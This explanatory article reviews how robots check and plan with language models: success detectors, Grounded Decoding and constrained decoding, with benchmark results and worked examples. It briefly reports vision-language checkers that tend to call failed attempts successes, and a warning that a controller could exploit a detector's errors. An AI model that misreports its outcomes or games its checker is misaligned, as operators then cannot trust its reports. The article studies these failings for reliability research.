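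The same reading suggested a bias towards reporting success. In one case, Gemma's written reasoning raised but did not settle the question of whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at its opening, then concluded that the attempt had succeeded. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma described the apple as visible inside the bowl. Gemini 3 Flash also missed many failures. Of the 30 attempts from one source, all of them failures, it caught 12 in the main test and 17 in a later run with different settings. Two of the specialised detectors had the opposite bias and called almost everything a failure.

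Gemma wrote more before these errors than before right answers, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so it is unlikely that the model simply gave hard cases too little attention. But hard cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how making the model reason longer about the same video would affect its answer.

Surprisingly, all five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were only 0.002 and 0.003. Guardian, the best of the five, scored 0.627 against 0.629 for its base model. Excluding the two sources that Guardian's developers had released widened the gap, to 0.596 against 0.639. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that some published results looked better than they were. RoboFAC's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so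 a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Cropping the image helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash first looked at four frames and, without knowing the outcome, drew a box around the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. It then judged the attempt from the cropped video. Its mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, which would raise the six-step success rate in the example from about 49% to 54%. The gain was nearly 11 points on one simulated source, where the important objects were small, but scores fell on some other sources. Overall, cropping corrected 223 wrong judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, it raised Gemini's score only from 0.57 to 0.59.

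### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

FailBench does not include newer general models, but an October test in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) includes several. Chen fine-tuned an open vision-language model on 52,598 recorded attempts, including some on the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, then tested it on 268 other SO-101 attempts and on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside the fine-tuning data.

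| Detector | Images of each attempt | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10, plus final views from any other cameras | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | Same as RoboJev | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped on the familiar robot but not on unfamiliar ones. If each detector were equally accurate on successes and failures, RoboJev's two scores would mean six-step success rates of 88% and 51% in the earlier example. Someone who tested the detector only on the SO-101 would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on other robots.

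The general models also did well on the SO-101, so familiarity is not the only reason for the high scores. The recordings come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources, but Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 there. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the tests also used different attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues used only those by the collection's most successful control policy, whose failures may be closer to success and harder to spot, while Chen's test covers seven policies.

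RoboJev compares the probabilities of two possible answers, "true" and "false", and converts them into an estimated chance of success without writing an explanation. This takes about a quarter of a second. The estimates differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and about 15 points on the unseen laboratories and robots, where they were often too low. A developer who set the robot to retry below a certain probability would need to choose that threshold again for each new setting. Chen cautions against using the detector to control a robot without further tests, because a controller could exploit its errors or stop an attempt too early.

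Some outcomes are not visible. Chen had one person label 200 videos shared by members of the public, and the outcome was unclear in 65.

### Checking on a real robot

In *PLanAR*, Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026) measured how unreliable checking affects a working robot. Their system describes each action by the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. For example, picking up a can requires an empty gripper and should end with the can in the gripper. A vision-language model checks the conditions before each action and the effects afterwards, and if a check fails, the system retries or makes a new plan. The researchers ran 20 sorting trials with each of several models on a real arm, and separately tested the models' checking on 61 cases from earlier runs.

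| Model | Correct action checks | Completed sorting trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 98.4% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95.1% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o* | 68.9% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 58.2% | 0% |

(* With separate software to locate objects.)

The models that checked better generally completed more trials, although the two weakest checkers both completed none. The models differ in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole pattern. Qwen-VL-Max, for example, produced a workable plan in only 17% of separate planning tests. Good checking is also not sufficient, since Gemini 3 Pro completed only 10% of the trials when it had to locate objects itself. Still, Guo and colleagues found that faulty checks were the main reason GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max failed. GPT-5.2 correctly judged all 16 photographs of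 finished tasks in another test, so its faulty checks did not reflect a general inability to judge scenes.

A common error was to report an empty gripper after a successful pick. In PLanAR, this false failure sends the robot back to the start of the action, where the next check requires the gripper to be empty. If that check is correct, it fails because the robot is holding the object, and the system has to replan. The assumption that repeats are harmless is therefore false in this case. The error is also the opposite of the bias in FailBench, which suggests that the direction of errors depends on the model and on exactly what it has to judge.

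Guo and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how checking errors compound. Sorting three objects takes six action checks, so a checker that is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of completing a trial without error. At 50% accuracy, the chance is under 2%. This calculation is stricter than the earlier retry example because it treats any wrong check as the end of the trial.

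Leaving out the checks can make the robot fail. In another experiment, a person moved a block during the robot's first grasp in a stacking task. Without checks, the robot never completed the stack correctly. With a single check at the end, it detected the mistake only after building the wrong tower, which then took extra work to fix. Checking after every action caught the error early, but each check with Gemini 3 Flash took about five seconds.

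### Signals from inside the robot

A detector can use more than video. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The training recordings need to be labelled only as successes or failures, without marking when the failure happened. The network updates its prediction during the attempt, so the robot can stop before it causes damage. Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help, sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

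The better version of SAFE had a mean AUC of 0.78 on simulated tasks outside its training. AUC is the chance that a method gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success, so guessing gives 0.50. Methods based on the probabilities of the action model's own output tokens scored only 0.54–0.62. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about failure that its output probabilities mostly lacked. However, each SAFE detector works only with the action model it was trained on, while a video-based detector can be used with any robot.

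Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, found a similar gap in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B. In their simulated task, one robot arm turned a key while the other pushed a door, and an attempt could fail because either arm acted too late. A simple classifier could identify the late arm almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, but the model's own answers ranged from worse than guessing to almost perfect, depending on the wording of the question.

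When Bonin and colleagues asked the same model whether an attempt had failed at all, its AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the positions and speeds of the arms' joints reached 0.92. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on other attempts at the same task, but joint readings also take far less computation to process than images.

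## How does Grounded Decoding steer a plan word by word?

Grounded Decoding, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, guides the language model while it is writing a command, whereas a success detector checks a step after the robot has attempted it. At each word, Grounded Decoding combines the language model's probabilities with a second score for how well the command so far fits the scene and the robot. The planner can then write its own commands instead of choosing from SayCan's fixed list.

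### Why scoring a whole list becomes impractical

SayCan scores every skill's name at every step, which is manageable for a few dozen skills but not when commands combine many objects with many places. In Huang and colleagues' simulated tabletop tests, most commands had the form "pick up [object] and place it on [place]", and the tasks used 57 objects. Moving any object onto any other gives 57 × 56 = 3,192 commands, not counting those that place an object at a corner of the table or in a position such as "on the right of d". At roughly a dozen words per command, SayCan would have to run about 38,000 words through the language model to choose a single step.

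The language model makes only about a dozen choices to write one command, because it produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary each time it adds a word. Once it has written "pick up the blue block", it has ruled out commands about other objects without scoring them.

A language model that writes freely can name objects that are missing or out of reach. Huang and colleagues scored every sensible tabletop command in four scenes and found that most were infeasible in each scene. The feasible commands were not always close in meaning, so the wording of a command is a poor guide to whether the robot can carry it out.

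### The rule and one word choice

Grounded Decoding gets the missing information from a grounding function, which takes the command so far and the robot's current state and returns a score. For each candidate word,

combined score = p(word after the instruction and earlier words) × g(command so far, including the word)

where p is the language model's probability and g is the grounding function. Strictly, the rule works on tokens, but treating each word as one token makes the examples easier to follow.

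In an invented example, a person asks a robot to put some blocks in bowls of matching colours. The language model has written "pick up the", and the next word will name a colour. The red block has another block on top of it, so the robot cannot lift it safely.

| Next word | Language probability | Grounding score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "blue" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
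| "green" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Blue has the highest combined score. The language model alone would choose red, and the grounding function alone could not distinguish blue from green. The program adds "blue" to the command and repeats the calculation for the next word. When the language model writes a token that marks the end of the command, such as a full stop, the program sends the command to the robot's policy.

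### Deriving the rule

Huang and colleagues start from the probability that a command W is the right one, given the robot's state S and the person's instruction I. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given". By Bayes' rule,

P(W | S, I) = P(S, I | W) × P(W) / P(S, I)

If the state and the instruction are independent once the command is fixed, the first factor splits into P(S | W) × P(I | W). Applying Bayes' rule to each part and collecting terms gives

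P(W | S, I) = [P(W | I) × P(W | S) / P(W)] × [P(S) × P(I) / P(S, I)]

The second bracket is the same for every command, so it does not affect which command scores highest. If every command is equally likely before the planner knows the instruction or the state, P(W) is also a constant, leaving

P(W | S, I) ∝ P(W | I) × P(W | S)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies P(W | I) and the grounding function supplies P(W | S).

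Huang and colleagues list three assumptions:

- The state and the instruction are independent.
- They are also independent given the command.
- All commands are equally likely in advance (a uniform prior).

The first assumption is not needed to choose a command. It only makes the second bracket equal to 1, and any other constant would give the same ranking.

The second assumption, that the instruction and the scene are independent once the command is fixed, is harder to defend. Suppose the right command is "bring the Pepsi". If the person asked for a Pepsi, we can infer little from the command about the other drinks on the counter. If the person asked for any soda except Coke, the same command is a sign that there were few alternatives to Pepsi. This link between the instruction and the scene is strongest for vague requests, where the planner most needs information about the scene.

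The assumption of a uniform prior is clearly false for a language model, since some commands are much more common in text than others. Without it, the rule would divide by P(W), which would reduce the advantage of common phrases.

P(W | S) must add up to 1 over all commands, but the scores that Huang and colleagues use need not. For example, a robot might have a 90% chance of success with each of ten different blocks, which gives scores that add up to 9. Such scores can still rank the commands sensibly, but multiplying them by the language model's probabilities gives a ranking score rather than a probability, much as in SayCan.

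### Why the last step is partly heuristic

The derivation so far scores a complete command once. To write the command word by word, Huang and colleagues replace this with a product that contains a grounding score for every partial command. For a command of three words, the grounding part becomes

g(word 1) × g(words 1–2) × g(words 1–3)

instead of g(words 1–3) alone. The two are not equal. If g were a true probability and the three words contributed factors of a, b and c, the full command would score abc. The product of the partial scores would be a × ab × abc = a³b²c, so the first word would count three times and the last word once.

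Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use ratios instead. Each new word contributes its partial score divided by the previous partial score:

g(word 1) × [g(words 1–2) / g(word 1)] × [g(words 1–3) / g(words 1–2)] = g(words 1–3)

The intermediate scores cancel, and the full command counts once.

The missing division does not affect greedy search, which adds the word with the highest product at each step and never reconsiders it. All candidates for the next word share the same earlier words, so dividing by the earlier score would scale every product equally and leave their order unchanged.

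Multiplying the grounding scores of partial commands can change which command wins when the program compares commands that began differently. Suppose two commands have equal language scores. The first has a grounding score of 0.9 once it has named its object and 0.5 once complete, while the second scores 0.6 at both points. The second should win because its score once complete is higher, but multiplying the scores gives the first 0.45 and the second 0.36.

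### Partial commands, greedy search and beam search

The grounding function has to score unfinished commands because it must influence each word before the language model writes the next one. A function that accepted only complete commands could reject "pick up the red block and place it on the red bowl" only after the language model had written all of it. Huang and colleagues want "pick up" to score highly if the robot can pick up any object. Once the command names an object, the score should be high only if the robot can pick up that object.

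Steering a plan word by word requires training on incomplete commands. For the tabletop robot, Huang and colleagues added shortened commands to the training examples, such as "pick up [object]" without a destination. In a simulated maze, they hid parts of the commands, so the policy learned that "go to red" could refer to a red key or a red door.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had already used a similar rule to control the style and topic of text. They define the partial score more exactly, as the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. They trained a classifier on the beginnings of many texts, labelling each beginning by whether the full text had that property. In one test, the program had to write the second line of a couplet, ending on the tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first,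 which put "clear" on the tenth. Its lines met all the formal requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and 0% for the original model.

For a robot, the equivalent score would be the average feasibility of the commands the language model is likely to write from this point. Loula and colleagues show that, with this ideal score, sampling one word at a time gives exactly the same distribution as scoring complete texts, but calculating that score usually takes too much computation. The score Huang and colleagues describe tends to be higher, because it is high whenever some feasible ending exists, even if the language model is very unlikely to write it.

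The colour example shows how this can go wrong. The robot can easily lift the blue block, so "blue" gets a high score. But the task calls for the blue bowl, which is out of reach. Suppose the best remaining words multiply the score by 0.10 for the blue block and by 0.60 for the green one:

| First choice | Product so far | Best remaining words | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
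| "green" | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |

Greedy search picks blue and cannot go back. Beam search keeps several partial commands, extends each of them and retains the ones with the highest scores. With room for two, it would keep both blue and green, then finish with the green block once the problem with the blue bowl appeared. It can still lose a good command if an early word scores too low to be kept. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the search also extended only to the end of the current command, not to the end of the task.

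Loula and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which samples several partial texts and weights them using the ratios above. It periodically drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. On tasks such as writing database queries, small models using this method outperformed models more than eight times their size, but none of the four test areas involved controlling a robot.

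### Where the grounding scores come from

Huang and colleagues used three kinds of grounding function. When several applied to one task, the program multiplied their scores together.

The first kind comes from the robot's own policy. In the maze, the policy learned through reinforcement learning, and its value function estimated whether a command was feasible, as in SayCan. On the tabletop, CLIPort produced two maps of the camera image, one for where to grasp and one for where to release, and the grounding score was the highest value in their sum. These raw outputs are not probabilities, which is another reason to treat the combined scores as rankings.

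The second kind is an object detector. In the kitchen, the detector OWL-ViT searched the camera image for each object that the language model might name, and its highest detection score became the grounding score. In one example, a person asked for a fruit and a soda other than Coke. If the scores that Huang and colleagues list are natural logarithms, the language model gave "grapefruit soda" a probability of about 0.82 and "pepsi" about 0.11. The detector gave Pepsi 13.6 and grapefruit soda 0, and the robot's plan named the Pepsi. But such a detector has no information about what the robot can do, so an object on a high shelf can score as well as one within reach.

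The third kind is a hand-written rule. The safety rule treated knives and red boxes as hazards and gave a score just above zero to any command containing the word "knife" or "red", which strongly penalised those commands but did not rule them out. This word match would also penalise a harmless command about a red apple. The milder preference rule gave a score of 0.5 to commands that mentioned either of two preferred objects and 0.1 to all others. A command without a preferred object could still win if the language model gave it a high enough probability to outweigh this factor of five.

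A simpler option would be to describe the scene in the prompt, as Inner Monologue does. Huang and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, but argue that some facts are hard to put into a short description. A list of visible objects does not show that one block is trapped under another, or that a door is locked and the key is in a different room.

### Results on the tabletop and in the maze

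The tabletop experiment had 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. InstructGPT wrote the commands and CLIPort carried them out. Huang and colleagues tested Grounded Decoding with greedy search and with beam search. They compared both with the same language model without grounding, and with a version of CLIPort that received the whole instruction without a planner. "Familiar" tasks appeared in CLIPort's training or in the language model's prompt.

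| Tasks | CLIPort, no planner | Language model alone | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, familiar | 40% | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Blocks and bowls, familiar | 62% | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| Packing boxes | 28% | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Letters, new | 10% | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Blocks and bowls, new | 10% | 28% | 44% | 50% |

Grounding raised the success rate in every group. The largest gain, from 11% to 79% on packing boxes, is the least informative because the grounding function had built-in safety and preference requirements that the language model alone had no way to infer. Huang and colleagues applied these requirements only during the test, and the prompt contained examples that broke the safety rule, such as packing a knife in a box.

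The other 16 tasks are a better test of whether information about the scene helps. On these, the mean success rate was 25% for the language model alone, 45% for greedy search and 53% for beam search. But beam search did worse than greedy search at stacking only the warm-coloured blocks, succeeding 35% of the time against 45%, a difference of only two runs.

The maze experiment tested longer plans. Huang and colleagues averaged each result over 100 randomly generated episodes.

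| Mazes | Reinforcement learning over skills | Language model alone | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 48% | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Hard | 31% | 54% | 78% | 88% |

In the easy and medium mazes, the instructions gave most of the steps, for example "open door blue, then open door red". The language model could largely copy them, so grounding could add little. A typical hard instruction was "traverse the rooms to get to the goal", so the right plan depended on the colours of the doors, which the language model could not see. The rise from 54% to 78% in the hard mazes is good evidence that the grounding function supplied this missing information. The further rise to 88% with beam search is less certain with 100 episodes, but it matches the general pattern in the tabletop results.

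### The kitchen test and the comparison with SayCan

In the real kitchen, Grounded Decoding chose only the names of objects. Before planning, InstructGPT wrote a short thought, such as "I will find the [pepsi] and the [apple]". The brackets switched the object detector on and off, so it affected only the words inside them. SayCan's usual scoring then selected the skills, with PaLM as the language model.

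| Requests | Correct plans, Grounded Decoding | Correct plans, SayCan | Completed tasks, Grounded Decoding | Completed tasks, SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object named | 85% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Object not named | 58% | 33% | 44% | 25% |

As expected, the detector made no difference when the person had already named the object. On ambiguous requests, such as "bring me a fruit", the share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58%. The evidence is fairly thin, because Huang and colleagues list only seven requests that name the object and ten ambiguous ones. The comparison also doesn't include the written thought without the detector. Ahn and colleagues had already shown that a short explanation before planning could help SayCan with indirect requests, so some of the gain may come from the written thought.

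In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues measured both the success rate and the number of tokens each method used:

| Method | Success rate | Tokens, relative to greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding, greedy search | 50% | 1 |
| Grounded Decoding, beam search | 60% | 4.3 |
| SayCan | 64% | 113.7 |

SayCan succeeded more often, probably because it scores every complete command on its list and so cannot lose a good one through a bad early word. Grounded Decoding with greedy search had a success rate 14 percentage points lower but used less than 1% of the tokens. Beam search closed most of that gap and still used about 26 times fewer tokens than SayCan. When all the commands fit on a list, Grounded Decoding mainly saves tokens, and this comparison gives no evidence that its scores are better guides to action. Its advantage is clearer when the commands can't be listed in advance.

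The token count may also understate how much computation Grounded Decoding needs. It requires a grounding score for each candidate word, and a large vision model could be slow to run for thousands of candidates. Yang and Klein reduced this computation by checking only the language model's 200 most likely words. Loula and colleagues apply fast checks to every word and run slower ones only on partial texts that they have already sampled.

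### The search for a general grounding function

Huang and colleagues built separate grounding functions for their three settings and left open whether a single one could work across many robots and tasks. Such a function would need to accept half-written commands and account for both the scene and what the particular robot can do. Work since 2025 provides parts of such a function, but not a complete one.

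General value models, which use visual observations of a robot to estimate how far it has progressed towards a goal described in words, are one candidate. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 35 two-armed tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. Among models given no examples of the tasks, Flora, which specialises in grading robot performance, had the highest overall score, 53. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48, Gemini 4 Argon 42 and Claude Opus 5.5 38.

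Scores varied widely between abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 for tracking progress over time but only 13 for recognising failures and recoveries, where even Flora scored 16. A model can therefore track a successful attempt closely and still give misleading values when something goes wrong. These models also evaluate what a robot has already done, whereas a grounding function has to evaluate a command before the robot acts on it.

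*TOPReward* (2026), one of the weaker performers in Liu and colleagues' comparison, uses an idea close to SayCan's language score. It estimates progress from the token probabilities inside a vision-language model instead of having the model write a percentage. It needs no task-specific training, but its two versions scored only 20 and 18 overall.

Other systems predict an action's outcome before the robot moves. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) trains a model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an action will succeed in the current situation. The probability of "yes" could in principle serve as a grounding score, although the model would also have to learn to judge unfinished commands. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) samples several possible movements from a policy. A video model generates the final image that each movement would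 produce, and a vision-language model compares the images to choose a movement. This evaluates the likely result in much more detail, but it chooses between movements after the task is set, and generating an image for every candidate word would probably be too slow.

A planner also needs to know what the robot can do, as well as what is in the scene. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a planner learns a robot's abilities from the robot's own attempts. The system, LITEN, uses GPT-5-mini to write a plan and a vision-language-action model to carry it out. Afterwards, GPT-5-mini compares images from before and after each step and records what failed and why. These notes go into the prompt for the next attempt.

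Shah and colleagues tested LITEN on three tasks with a real arm, running ten trials of up to five attempts each. Its success rate rose as the notes accumulated, while a planner that wrote a new plan each time without feedback almost never succeeded. In the stacking task, the planner often began by trying to stack three small blocks, which required more precision than the arm had, and learned to use larger cans and a plate instead. It sometimes misdiagnosed a failure. When the arm failed to place one block on another, the planner might reword the command to specify the exact centre of the block, although the real problem was the arm's precision. LITEN gives the planner some of the information that a grounding function would provide, but in words and only after several failed attempts.

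Another approach is to train the planner on robot tasks. *TouchWorld* (2026) distinguishes between a planner choosing the wrong step for the scene and choosing the right step but one that the robot's policy never learned. A planner with 4 billion parameters, trained on the stages of robot tasks and given a memory of earlier steps, outperformed a 32-billion-parameter planner without this training. This fits the criticism in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that separate grounding modules cannot reason together with the language model and often struggle with fine detail. Huang and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in 2023, suggesting that a single model for both language and grounding might do better than two models whose scores are multiplied.

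## Can constrained decoding guarantee a workable plan?

Grounded Decoding's safety rule makes a dangerous command less likely without ruling it out. Suppose the rule scores commands about a knife at 0.01 and commands about a spoon at 0.9. If the language model gives "knife" a probability of 0.95 and "spoon" 0.005, multiplying the two numbers for each word still puts "knife" ahead, at 0.0095 to 0.0045. A safety score of exactly zero would rule out "knife" whatever probability the language model gave it. Constrained decoding uses zeros in this way, with a program that gives zero probability to every token that would break a stated constraint as the language model writes.

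### Grammar masks

A common constraint is a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. A planner's grammar might require every step to name a known action and an object in the room. Before each new token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It then applies a grammar mask, setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

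*GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the mask depends on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the language model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. If the language model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, the 17 valid strings are equally likely, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. But the mask allows both digits at the first position, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time.

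Constrained decoding can produce nonsense in ordinary text. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a masking tool was used to generate a sentence ending in "in the park". The language model wrote an unrelated fragment, and the mask then forced the phrase onto the end.

A grammar mask can produce robot plans that run without errors but achieve nothing. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to list the conditions a plan should bring about to turn on a light. With a grammar mask, the model listed only that the person should be next to the light. This was already true, so the simulator accepted the plan and the light stayed off. When the model had to write actions instead, the mask raised the share of executable plans from 23.6% to 97.3%, but task success fell from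 21.3% to 1.4%. The model tended to write the shortest valid plan, whether or not it was useful.

### Looking ahead

A better rule weights each token by the chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the constraint:

score = p(token after the text so far) × P(finished text satisfies the constraint, given the text so far and the token)

In the five-digit example, a string that starts with 0 has a 1/16 chance of being valid, and a string that starts with 1 is certain to be valid. The scores are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 1/17 and 16/17, the right proportions.

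The formula resembles the one in Grounded Decoding, but here the second factor is a true probability, which is zero when no valid ending exists. Calculating this probability exactly is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, estimates it with two simpler models.

The first is a finite automaton, which reads a text one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. To check that a text contains "gets cold", it needs three states: one for having found none of the phrase, one for having just read "gets", and one for having found the whole phrase. The text satisfies the constraint if the automaton finishes in the third state.

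The second is a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical imitation of the language model. It moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and the probability of each token depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues trained it on text sampled from the language model.

Together, the two models reduce the future to a pair of states, and a program can calculate the chance of success for every pair by working backwards. At the end of the text, the chance is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With k tokens left, hidden state h and automaton state s,

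V(h, s, k) = sum over h′ and x of P(h′ given h) × P(x given h′) × V(h′, s′, k − 1)

where h′ is the next hidden state, x is the next token and s′ is the automaton's state after reading x.

The hidden Markov model is only an approximation, but its errors cannot break the guarantee, because V is zero whenever no valid ending exists, whatever the model's other probabilities are. Errors affect only the ranking of the valid tokens, so they can make the text worse but not invalid. In a test that required a sentence containing several given words, Ctrl-G met the requirement every time, while FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier, met it 47% of the time.

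### Meta-Ctrl and the closed dishwasher

Whether a robot can carry out a step depends on the state of the room as well as on the step's wording. In one demonstration, a robot arm had to put a mug, a cup and a pot into a closed dishwasher. Llama 3 8B wrote six valid-looking steps that alternated between grabbing an object and putting it in the dishwasher, but no step opened the door. An open door is a precondition for putting objects inside, meaning it must be true before that action can work.

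A single automaton could in principle check both the wording and the preconditions, but it would need a separate state for every combination of a position in the text and a condition of the room. Yidou-Weng and colleagues calculate that a typical task in the VirtualHome simulator would require 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory.

Meta-Ctrl uses two automata instead. One reads tokens and checks the syntax, such as the spelling of actions and the placement of brackets. The other reads whole actions, which the paper calls meta-tokens, and tracks what the robot is holding, which containers are open and which goals the plan has met. When the language model finishes writing an action, a parser passes it to the second automaton as a single symbol. Separating the two levels reduces the total to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

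While the language model is partway through an action, the program has to consider every action that the text could become:

P(valid plan) = sum over actions a of P(a given the tokens so far) × P(valid syntax given the tokens and a) × P(action rules satisfied given the earlier actions and a)

This factorisation is exact if every sequence of actions has only one valid spelling, which the syntax automaton enforces. In practice, hidden Markov models estimate the probabilities.

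An invented example shows how lookahead differs from a mask. A robot with two hands is holding a mug in front of a closed dishwasher.

| Next action | Language score | Estimated chance that the rest of the plan works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the dishwasher | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the sink | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Open the dishwasher | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |

Both methods rule out the first action. With a mask, the robot would then walk to the sink, since it could still come back and open the door later. Lookahead favours opening the door now because more of the plans that start that way reach the goal. In the demonstration, Meta-Ctrl's plan opened the dishwasher first and then continued with the same six steps as before.

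### From executable plans to completed tasks

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl on 100 simulated household tasks from a benchmark called Watch-And-Help, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Executable plans | Subgoals met | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| With syntax constraints | 1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 100% | 70.5% | 47% |

Syntax constraints barely helped because most of the model's text was already well formed. The missing preconditions mattered much more. When the researchers ran plans from ProgPrompt, an earlier planner, in the same simulator, 60 of the 100 failed at grabbing an object and 21 at putting an object into something. Typical causes were full hands and closed containers.

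The test gave the planner the correct goal, so it did not measure how well Meta-Ctrl interprets a person's request. SayCan's published score on these tasks is 1%, but it was measured with a different language model, a different simulator and instructions in ordinary language, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Results on a second benchmark, the Embodied Agent Interface, show how much each part of Meta-Ctrl contributed. The benchmark includes 342 tasks from VirtualHome and 100 from BEHAVIOR, another household simulator. Llama 3 8B generated the plans in every row except the third.

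| Method | Completed, VirtualHome | Executable, VirtualHome | Completed, BEHAVIOR | Executable, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 16% |
| Syntax mask | 1.4% | 97.3% | 12% | 20% |
| Search through the action rules, no language model | 83.8% | 93.1% | 31% | 77% |
| Mask for syntax and action rules | 81.7% | 87.5% | 33% | 85% |
| Lookahead, all future actions equally likely | 90.7% | 97.7% | 36% | 89% |
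| Lookahead, trained model (Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4% | 97.7% | 34% | 89% |

Most of the improvement comes from the rules. A simple search that used no language model and accepted any sequence of actions satisfying the rules completed only about seven percentage points fewer VirtualHome tasks than Meta-Ctrl and three points fewer BEHAVIOR tasks. When the planner had to list intermediate conditions for the BEHAVIOR tasks instead of actions, this search beat Meta-Ctrl, 52% to 36%.

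On VirtualHome, combining the language model with a mask for the same rules worked slightly worse than the search, and adding lookahead raised the mask's result by about nine points. However, training the lookahead to imitate the language model did not improve task success over treating all future actions as equally likely. Some necessary actions, such as plugging in an appliance, never occurred in about 100 million tokens of the language model's output, so the trained lookahead gave them a very low probability and penalised plans that needed them.

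### Where the rules came from

On BEHAVIOR, 89% of Meta-Ctrl's plans were executable but only 34% completed the task. The automaton normally allows a plan to end only when the goals are met according to its own record. When an executable plan still fails, the likely cause is that the automaton lacked a goal, Meta-Ctrl had dropped the action rules for that task, or the automaton's record differed from the simulator.

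The two benchmarks supply very different amounts of information. Both prompts include the goals, but VirtualHome's also lists properties of the objects, such as whether the robot can open or grab them. In VirtualHome, 82% of the preconditions follow directly from the prompt, compared with 24% in BEHAVIOR. Yidou-Weng and colleagues supplied some of the missing information with BEHAVIOR's published classification of objects, five general rules of their own and a restriction on which objects a plan may open. The restriction alone raised task success by three points.

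Some of these rules were too strict and rejected 17 of the benchmark's 100 correct plans. For example, one rule treats buckets and baskets as having no lid, but the benchmark's plans include a step to open them. On those 17 tasks, Meta-Ctrl fell back to checking only syntax, so it no longer guaranteed that preconditions were met.

The researchers also tested newer general models without constraints. On the VirtualHome action tasks, the best, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 87.9%, slightly below Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl. On BEHAVIOR, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 84% of tasks, far more than Meta-Ctrl, and 89% of its plans were executable, the same share as Meta-Ctrl's. A stronger language model can apparently infer many preconditions that nobody has written down, but this does not guarantee a workable plan. The comparison does not include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

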